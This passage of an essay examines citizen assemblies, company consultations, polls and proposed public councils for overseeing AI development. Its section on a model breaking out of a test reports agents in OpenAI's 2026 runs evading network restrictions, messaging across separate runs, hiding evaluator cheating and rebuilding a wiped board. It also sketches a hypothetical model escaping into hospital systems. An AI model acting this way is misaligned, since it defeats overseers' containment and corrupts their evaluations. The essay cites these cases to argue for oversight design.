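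People who decline to take part are harder to study. Vincent Jacquet interviewed 34 Belgians who had turned down an invitation. Some were busy or disliked speaking in public, while others felt they knew too little about politics or expected politicians to ignore the result. Payment and childcare help busy people, but only a record of governments acting on recommendations would persuade those who expect to be ignored.

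### When AI companies asked the public

In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. The sample broadly matched the country in age, sex, income and region, but the organisers screened out people who knew little about AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept the statements that had support across different groups of voters and rewrote them as a constitution.

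About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do instead of what it should avoid. Anthropic then trained one model on each document. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, such as age and disability.

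So a company can use rules from the public without making its model worse. But this was a poll with an unusual voting system, and participants never discussed anything with each other. The Odyssean Institute, which is developing its own method of public deliberation, cites vague statements such as "AI should be more convenient" as evidence that the organisers told people too little about the task. The constitution also affected only part of the training.

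Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024. It didn't repeat the experiment for the much longer constitution its staff wrote in 2026.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each. Andrew Konya's team combined online discussion with GPT-4, which turned points of agreement into draft rules on how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. The team could run the process in two weeks with more than 1,500 Americans for about $10,000. Between 75% and 81% of people supported the final rules, and support was at least 70% in every group the team measured, including Democrats and Republicans.

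That is far cheaper and faster than an assembly, and it produced real agreement, but OpenAI had never promised to adopt anything. In 2024 OpenAI created a small team to continue the work, and in 2025 it compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people around the world. It made some changes as a result and declined others.

Meta's forums came closest to proper assemblies. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) describes how representative samples of people read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. She counts 1,500 people from six countries in the two forums on generative AI, fewer than Landemore's figure. Participants accepted many uses of chatbots as long as users knew what was going on. Siu is associate director of the Stanford laboratory that runs the forums with Meta, yet she argues that voluntary experiments aren't enough. She cites press reports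 about Meta's internal chatbot guidelines as a reminder that small groups still write such rules in private.

Meta has continued with the method. In 2025 it joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum about AI agents. But Rose, who worked on Meta's programme, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that many early efforts to consult the public on AI were "nice to have" and easy to keep separate from real decisions.

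The questions the companies chose help explain why. All three asked people how a chatbot should behave. Chwalisz objects in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* that the companies set the agenda and often leave the key questions off it. OpenAI took a Pentagon contract in 2025, and Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in 2026, but neither company put its decision to a public panel.

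### An assembly on AI in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held the first American civic assembly on AI policy in spring 2026, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The assembly considered how the county government should use AI. Civic Genius, the organiser, mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It wanted 40 members. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote. Five foundations funded the assembly. Members were paid $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour, less than the state's minimum wage.

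KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) suggests that the discussion was good. Members questioned professors and company leaders, and acted out scenes such as a heart patient's call to a confused AI emergency operator. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, began to think more about its social effects. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county from using AI at all, but came to see its value for translation.

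The process also had faults. Facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres because the county doesn't control most of them, so a few members wrote their own list and got it into an appendix. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, which meant members couldn't question the people who use the county's AI tools.

Recommendations needed 80% support, or 24 of 29 votes, and 35 passed. A proposal that the county use AI to help employees but not to replace a whole department got 23 votes (79%) and failed by one. The members agreed that humans should make final decisions and that the county should tell residents when they are dealing with AI. They also asked for a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would be a small public council.

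The county council had agreed to receive the recommendations but had not committed to adopting them. It formally thanked the assembly in July (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* lists a November event where two councillors who sponsored the project were due to discuss it. The council doesn't appear to have turned any of the 35 recommendations into law by early December. Five months isn't long for a local government, but Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, told Barrett and Greene that the recommendations were "pretty implementable". If she is right, a continued failure to act would be hard to excuse.

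### Cheaper versions in Utah and California

A group of Utah nonprofits tried a simpler approach in May 2026. The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* describes open meetings, including one at a public library, and an online poll. In the poll, 93% supported stronger precautions for young people who use AI, and 90% wanted protection for workers whose jobs AI threatens. Respondents chose to take part, so their views may differ considerably from those of Utahns as a whole. The facilitator told the meeting that "we are not deciding policy today", and no official had promised to respond.

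California's version has more political weight. Engaged California, a state programme, began as a pilot after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that the pilot produced civil and useful comments but struggled to represent the population. In May 2026, the state opened a round on AI to every resident. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) outlines a second phase, in which a smaller group that reflected the state's workforce would discuss the public's ideas live. The state told residents that this was "not just another comment box" (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you*). But the first phase was opt-in, which is weaker than a lottery of addresses because people who never heard of the survey couldn't answer it.

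Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part, roughly one Californian in 14,000. They most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The governor promised in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) that the results would help guide policy. Their influence will be hard to check, because California had already passed SB 53 before the consultation, and any new safety law might have passed without it.

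CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) describes a law that makes the programme permanent from January 2027 if the legislature funds it. The state must report each year on whether it carried out earlier recommendations and whether they helped, which makes the programme's results somewhat easier to check. A similar duty would have prevented much of the argument over France's 149 proposals. The law also bars outside funders from choosing the topic or joining the discussion. Few AI companies have accepted rules like these for their own consultations.

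### How three governments used public comments

Most governments still consult by publishing a document and inviting comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three such consultations on AI:

| Country | Comments | Per million people | Who wrote them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 510 | About 19 | 36% of the published ones came from individuals |
| United States | 326 | About 1 | 74% came from individuals |
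| Colombia | 73 | About 1.4 | 58% came from academics |

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments advertised widely or gave people enough information to comment well, and that officials didn't show they had responded to what they heard. Australia made the most effort, with an online town hall for 345 people and several round tables.

The main problem is that the commenters chose themselves. They also wrote separately, so officials received hundreds of opinions but couldn't tell what these people would have accepted after hearing one another. A minister can easily find a comment among them to support almost any decision. The low numbers matter less, since an assembly of 100 people is smaller than Australia's list of comments.

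### AI as mediator and stand-in

AI could make deliberation cheaper by helping people find common ground. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine asks each member of a small group for a written opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each person would rank them. The system shows the group the likely winner, collects criticisms and produces a revised statement. In experiments published in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. But the participants never talk to each other directly, so they may miss what they would learn from a conversation.

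Some researchers go further and let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 746 people, who divided a budget between four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining the discussion, sending an agent that had interviewed them, and giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion.

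The other four members in the "direct" discussion were AI agents too, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with a real assembly. All eight researchers work at Google DeepMind, which could sell or use such a system.

In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues also found that an agent had more influence if its owner told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude also had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral's model had the least. Human discussions have loud and stubborn people too, but a facilitator can ask them to give others a turn. It would be a less familiar problem if a citizen's agent lost an argument because of which company made it.

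Simulated citizens may also agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues had agents write rules for swarms of AI agents, with simulated people behind them. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, so the researchers switched to dividing a budget to produce conflict. In Snohomish County, residents couldn't immediately agree even on how often an AI system could be wrong before the county should stop using it, with some proposing 15% of the time and others 5%.

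## Should a council oversee AI development, and which decisions could it take?

Engineers can measure an AI system's error rate, but they can't determine by measurement whether Snohomish County should tolerate a rate of 5% or 15%. Supporters of a public council think that many decisions about AI development are like this, and that a few companies now make them for everyone else.

### How much risk is acceptable?

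Supporters of a public council argue from three premises. Anyone who calls a model safe enough accepts some risk in return for some benefit. Knowing how to build models doesn't make a person a better judge of that tradeoff. And people who profit from a release shouldn't be the only ones who judge it. If all three are true, somebody outside the company should share the decision, and a group that resembles the public has a good claim to do so.

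Critics answer that facts and values are hard to separate. Suppose releasing a model would save 50 lives through better medicine but carries a small chance, *p*, of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Someone who weighs all deaths equally would release it if *p* were below 0.5%, because 0.5% of 10,000 is 50. A council that considered deaths in a sudden disaster twice as bad would set the limit at 0.25%. But if experts' estimates of *p* range from 0.1% to 1%, the choice of expert matters more than the council's values, and its members have little basis for choosing.

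The council could avoid some of this difficulty by setting its limit before anyone estimates *p*, and by deciding who must prove that a model meets it. A developer that couldn't rule out a 1% chance would then have to wait. Nobody can estimate such chances very precisely yet, so the council would probably have to base its limits on events inspectors can observe, such as a model reaching an outside computer without permission.

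### Should people who bear a risk have a say in it?

Another argument is that people should have a say in decisions that put them at serious risk. AI development puts nearly everyone at some risk, including people who never use AI, so nearly everyone should have a say in it.

Himmelreich (*Against “Democratizing AI”*, 2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation doesn't meet a real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that cause injustice. He also thinks it creates moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. The duplication is easy to see, since voters already elect legislators who can regulate AI. People don't generally expect a citizens' vote on each new drug or aircraft.

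But a new body would be redundant only if existing ones oversaw AI adequately. Austin writes that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into whether AI was harming consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the White House Accord with several of the companies under investigation. Days later, President Trump put him on the task force that manages the government's relations with those companies. Austin worries that officials could follow their own preferences, without any vote in Congress, in deciding which cooperation between companies to tolerate and which to threaten with prosecution.

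In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may still have drawbacks.

Himmelreich's argument is also stronger against mass participation than against a council, because a council would take up the time of only about 100 people. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and a council that advised a regulator could be one way to do that.

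A small council gives very few people a direct say. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If a lottery filled 100 seats every two years, 3,000 people would serve in 60 years, so an adult would have about a 1 in 90,000 chance of ever serving. Almost everyone else would have a say only through members who were like them.

### Why should anyone else accept its judgement?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks it is a serious problem if an assembly's decisions bind other citizens. Assembly members spend months hearing evidence that other citizens never hear, and may come to quite different opinions from theirs. Those citizens can't vote the members out and may not understand their reasons, so they have to defer to the decision blindly. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont replies to critics of this view and compares the idea that assembly members are "citizen-representatives"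 with populists' claims to embody the people.

Many members of Taiwan's 2024 assembly on online scams initially wanted to force platforms to reveal how their algorithms work. Support fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the disadvantages, according to Stanger (2026) in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*. By then the members were better informed, but their views had probably moved away from those of other Taiwanese people.

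Landemore defends assemblies by comparing them with elected parliaments. Most voters haven't studied the bills their representatives pass either, and elections favour people who are unusually confident, well connected or rich. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, introducing a debate on Landemore's book *Open Democracy*, explains that Landemore wants ordinary citizens at the centre of government instead of these "extraordinary" people. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, and citizens could vote to approve the system without choosing its members.

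This is a good reply to anyone who thinks elections solve the problem of deference, but elections do let voters remove a government they dislike. With a council, they can only wait for the next draw. Lafont's objection is therefore much stronger against a council with the final word than against one that advises. Ireland's abortion assembly, for example, made a recommendation, which politicians debated before the whole country voted. A person can also avoid following advice blindly, for instance by checking the reasons given and whether members who first shared her opinion changed their minds.

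### Would a lottery keep lobbyists out?

Supporters of a council chosen by lottery argue that it would be hard to lobby. Companies can influence politicians by donating to them, threatening to fund an opponent, or holding out the prospect of a later job. Members chosen by lottery need no donations and never face re-election, and companies cannot try to win them over before they are chosen.

After the draw, though, a company would need to persuade only 51 of 100 members, and would have two years to do so. The clean record of past assemblies is weak evidence that the council would resist corruption, because most could only give advice, so few companies had much reason to corrupt them.

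It may be easier still to influence the people who prepare the council's evidence. In American federal cases, for example, a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens decides whether a suspect should stand trial, but the prosecutor chooses what evidence they hear. In the year to September 2010, federal prosecutors took about 162,000 suspects to court and recorded only 11 cases in which a grand jury refused to indict. This comparison exaggerates prosecutors' influence, because they drop many weak cases themselves and minor ones never reach a grand jury. Even so, grand jurors probably rarely reach a conclusion the prosecutor didn't want.

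Trial juries benefit from hearing witnesses called by both sides. A council could similarly let developers and their critics each choose some of the experts, publish everything its members read, and forbid members to take gifts or later jobs from a developer. To test how much its briefing sways members, it could have half of them first read material by supporters of a proposal and the other half first read material by opponents, then have everyone vote before meeting. With 50 people in each half, chance could easily produce a 10-point gap in support between the halves, but a 30-point gap would suggest that the briefing strongly influenced the votes.

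Some political scientists make the more basic objection that randomly chosen people have no organisation behind them. A trade union or a patients' group can keep up pressure for years after a decision, while an assembly disbands. When the United States redesigned the formula that allocates donated kidneys, doctors, patients and donors' families argued for a decade before reaching a compromise most could accept. They kept negotiating because they cared about the outcome and would meet again. A standing council would last longer than an assembly, but it would still need organised allies to get its recommendations into law.

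### Secrets, legislatures and foreign companies

A council would sometimes need evidence that is too dangerous to publish, such as a record of a model helping to design a pathogen. Ordinary citizens already handle confidential material as grand jurors, who swear an oath of secrecy. Military secrets would be harder to share, because security checks would exclude some of the people drawn by lot and make the council less representative of the public.

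*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) suggests a compromise for decisions about AI, in which an outside supervisor reads the full record of a decision and the public reads a summary. Officials may classify the record's contents but never its existence. This compromise is more open than the US government's current arrangement, which Stanger describes. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. A classified process determines which models qualify.

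Elected politicians may also see a council as a competitor. In a poll of more than 200 British politicians, 45% of the MPs surveyed worried about such bodies duplicating their work, though 64% had worked with one or would consider it (Carnegie UK, *Poll reveals politicians’ attitudes toward initiatives like citizens’ juries*, 2026). Letting parliament choose the council's questions would reduce the overlap, but parliament could then keep awkward questions away from the council.

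Any national overseer would have limited power over foreign developers. An American council couldn't stop DeepSeek from training a model in China. It could propose conditions for selling the model in the United States, but people could still download an open-weight version. The same limits would apply to an expert agency or an act of Congress.

### What the polls asked

Most Americans want independent checks on AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% oppose it. Only 24% have some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes a poll of 1,202 adults in late September, in which 81% put safety before innovation and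 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. It isn't clear whether respondents would choose safety or staying ahead of China if they could have only one.

Other polls also found public support for AI oversight. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered.

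Several pollsters asked more directly who should be in charge. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a Gallup survey on who should write the rules and run the tests. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers trust in the political parties. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on 24,493 people surveyed in 11 countries in 2024 and 2025.

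| Source | What people were deciding | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight | Who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should make the rules for AI developers (more than one answer allowed) | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI systems before release (more than one answer allowed) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
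| AP-NORC | Which party would do a better job on AI | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| Sacchi and Buzzelli | Whether to create an independent authority for generative AI | In favour: about 60% in Italy and South Korea, over 80% in Britain |

None of these results measures support for a council of ordinary citizens. Someone who wants "independent safety standards" may be thinking of engineers, a federal agency or private auditors. The Gallup result suggests that many people have experts in mind, at least for testing. The 39% who trust neither party might welcome a council or distrust it too.

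Two surveys are slightly more relevant. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. That is a rather easy choice, and the public could decide through Congress rather than a council. Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll for his new organisation. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. In a British survey described by TechRound, 52% wanted public involvement before AI enters public services and 20% would leave the decision to specialists, but using AI in a local council office is very different from developing a frontier model.

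In Verasight's survey, almost everyone had a view on whether independent reviewers should check powerful models. But when asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a particular model was safe, the government or Anthropic, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. People seem much readier to say what protection they want than to judge whether a particular model is safe, which is useful to know when designing a council.

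### Four different jobs

That suggests dividing the work of oversight, which requires deciding what risks are acceptable, finding out what went wrong in an incident, responding to emergencies, and judging afterwards whether everyone behaved properly.

| Job | Typical question | Time available | Could a council do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting values | Which risks are worth taking, and for whose benefit? | Months | Yes, with expert advice |
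| Diagnosing an incident | How did the model get out, and what did it touch? | Hours to weeks | No |
| Emergency response | What has to stop now? | Seconds to days | Only by setting rules in advance |
| Later review | Did the company and the officials act as they should have? | Months | Yes, using the experts' findings |

The values at stake go beyond safety. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that people want the strictest rules on workplace AI when it destroys jobs without raising the company's profits, and much less strict rules when it also creates new jobs. The frontier developers' proposals mostly concern loss of control, so a council that set its own agenda might well spend more time on work and wages than Altman or Amodei expects.

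### A model that breaks out of a test

OpenAI's problems in 2026 show why the jobs need different people. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training runs and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were meant to be separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another board within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

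Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary company from earlier, is testing a new model called L-5, and L-5 gets out and enters a hospital's computers.

| Time since the escape | What has to happen | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds | Cut off the model | Automatic controls or an engineer on duty |
| Hours | Find out what it reached and warn the hospital | Security specialists |
| 72 hours or 15 days | Report to the state, if the law covers the incident | Larkspur's lawyers |
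| A few weeks | Decide whether to release the next model | Larkspur's managers, and a regulator if it has the power |
| Three months | Finish briefing a newly drawn council | The council's staff and experts |

If Larkspur releases a new model every four weeks, it will have released three before a new council's members finish their briefing. A council already in session could meet within days, but its members couldn't read network logs, and 100 people can't hold a useful vote in seconds.

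Their best chance to influence the emergency comes a year before it. In that time they could recommend answers to questions such as these:

- What should trigger a halt? They might choose any unauthorised contact with an outside system, even if it looks harmless.
- Who may restart the model? They might require approval from someone Larkspur doesn't pay.
- How soon must Larkspur tell the victim? A hospital would need to know well before a 15-day deadline.
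- How long may an official's emergency order last? They might let it expire after two weeks unless a court renews it.

Stock exchanges already work this way. If the main American share index falls 7%, the exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. The rule applies for most of the trading day, and it means nobody has to decide during a panic whether a 7% fall is enough to justify stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite such halts as an example of a stop that people designed while they were calm.

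The same preparation would expose a gap in the reporting rules. If L-5 copied the hospital's files but hurt nobody, Larkspur might not have to report it to the state under California's SB 53. A patient on the council would probably notice this gap, though an engineer would have no particular reason to.

The council could also act after the specialists have finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record who made each important decision, who challenged it, and whether anyone could still reverse it. Reviewers would then check whether staff disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing, and refrained from retaliating against critics. Suppose a Larkspur engineer had reported strange traffic six weeks before the escape and a manager had closed the report without comment. Council members could judge the manager's conduct without understanding computer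 networks.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision rather than its outcome. This protects a manager who made a reasonable choice and had bad luck. It is especially important for a council, whose members may find it hard to imagine how small the danger looked beforehand if they have just heard from a harmed patient.

The public can also contribute evidence without sitting on a council. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system to collect such reports and act when a pattern appears, much as American health officials collect reports of vaccine side effects. Complaints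 on social media tend to reveal funny or shocking faults, while complaints about a less striking fault that affects a small group may never spread. A council could use the collected reports to choose what to review, though people who report problems aren't a representative sample either.

### How could a council get real power?

A council whose advice nobody has to follow may do more harm than good to trust in government. In a survey experiment in Ireland, *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) found that an assembly could make a decision seem more legitimate, but that this gain could disappear when politicians ignored its recommendation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) distinguishes an authority's commitment to follow a democratic decision from its legal and technical ability to bind itself to do so.

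| Means | Main obstacle in the United States | Main obstacle in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A statute that makes the council's decisions binding | The Constitution restricts who may appoint people with significant federal power | EU institutions can't hand broad policy choices to an outside body |
| A licence that requires developers to respect limits the council proposed | Presidential control of agencies, less deference from courts, and free-speech claims | The AI Act would need amending |
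| Conditions on government contracts | Conditions that reach beyond the contract may violate free speech | Conditions must relate to what the government is buying |
| A duty to respond to recommendations | Few, but the government can say no | Few, but the Commission can say no |

A binding council would face a serious constitutional obstacle in the United States. Under the Appointments Clause, the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint federal officials who exercise significant authority, and the Senate must also approve the most senior ones. A lottery therefore could not appoint the council's members by itself. A department head could formally appoint the people selected by lottery, but might then be able to reject or dismiss them. Randomly chosen Americans already hold real power as jurors, but the Constitution specifically provides for juries.

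Licences avoid this problem because an agency makes the final decision and the council only proposes limits. But Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The Court has also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. Colson of the AI Policy Institute told TIME in 2024 that the ruling on deference made it harder for Congress to delegate decisions about AI. An agency could enforce a clear instruction, such as a ban on releasing untested models, with much less legal risk than a vague one to keep AI "acceptable to the public". Developers of open-weight models could also argue that a licence restricts speech, since American courts have treated some computer code as speech.

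Frazier chose government contracts for his council because using them requires no general power over the industry. The government may specify what it buys, but in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that officials couldn't make groups that received money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A developer could cite that case if officials tried to dictate the values of models it sold to everyone else. Frazier's plan is less open to that challenge because it lets developers keep offering other models, although that also makes the plan weaker.

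The 1958 *Meroni* judgment restricts the powers that EU institutions can delegate. The Court of Justice relaxed the rule in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency ban certain trades under precise conditions and with review by courts. A council that decided how much AI risk Europeans should accept would have the kind of broad discretion that the court is still reluctant to let institutions delegate. A single country would struggle to create its own licence for AI models, because the AI Act generally stops member states from adding restrictions. Amending the Act would require a proposal from the Commission and approval by the European Parliament and national governments.

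A duty to respond to a council's recommendations is much easier to create. The European Commission already has to reply within six months to any petition signed by a million citizens from at least seven countries under the European Citizens' Initiative, and it could have to reply to a council within the same time. However, a government could fulfil this duty and still reject every recommendation.

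Kornbluh describes a device that could discourage an agency from refusing a council's recommendations, or at least from delaying its reply. When Congress tightened the rules on hazardous waste in 1984, it wrote strict defaults that took effect if the regulator missed its deadlines. An AI law could likewise apply a strict limit, already written by Congress, if the agency hadn't answered a recommendation with reasons within six months. The council would still have no binding authority, so the law would have a better chance of surviving in court.

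A company wouldn't have to wait for any of this. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a developer first publish who can stop its systems, then sign a contract giving an outsider the power to do so, and later accept a law. Any developer could publish that information next week without slowing its work.

### An agency, a law or several vetoes

Kornbluh wants Congress to write specific duties for developers and create an expert agency with its own source of funding. She doesn't propose a citizens' council. The government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, she writes, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Unlike a council, a well-funded agency could hire engineers, inspect training runs and act within hours.

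The head of an expert agency has to please the president to keep the job, and the agency's engineers may hope to work for AI companies later. They also can't determine from their expertise alone how many lives a delay is worth. A council could usefully advise the agency, but if a country could afford only one of the two, the agency would almost certainly prevent more accidents.

Ordinary legislation answers Lafont's objection best, because every voter can punish the people who pass it. Members of Congress have already made several proposals, which Kornbluh lists:

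- Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.
- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want the biggest developers to be able to switch off their most powerful models at any time.
- Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have testers whom the government assigns check models before release, and would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries.
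- Mark Kelly would give technical and security agencies six months to publish standards for different levels of danger.

She would also let citizens sue companies that break the rules, as American environmental laws do. This would give far more people a direct role than a lottery for 100 seats would, although it would mainly help people who can find a lawyer.

Whether Congress passes any of this depends partly on how much voters care. If they do rank AI last of 13 issues, a legislator can side with the companies at little political risk, and a council would be useful for keeping the subject under discussion. But Claims Journal describes AI as a key issue in the 2026 midterm elections, with many candidates from both parties running against its expansion. Congress has less need for a council to tell it what voters want when they care more about AI.

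Stanger prefers to spread power outside government. She wants libraries and other civic institutions to run small AI systems under local rules, and users to be able to take their data to another provider. She estimates that the first 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. Her plan would give people alternatives to the large companies, but it wouldn't stop those companies from training a dangerous model.

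The last alternative is to give several independent bodies a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, a "no-go" from any station stops the countdown. Suppose an agency, an outside auditor and a safety officer inside the company each have a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model. If any one of them can block it, the model gets through only when all three miss the danger, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3³). This assumes their mistakes are independent. If all three rely on the same developer-run test, they could miss the danger together almost 30% of the time.

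Vetoes also block safe models. If each body wrongly rejects 10% of safe models, the three together would block about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce that to less than 3%, but about 22% of dangerous models would get through.

A citizens' council would be a poor choice to hold a fourth veto. Its members would mostly rely on the other bodies' evidence, so they would add delay and probably catch little that the others had missed. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that whoever can order a stop should have something to lose by failing to do so, and a council member has no such stake because she leaves when her term ends. But the council could decide whether it is better to block 27% of safe models or let through 22% of dangerous ones, a question engineers can't settle.
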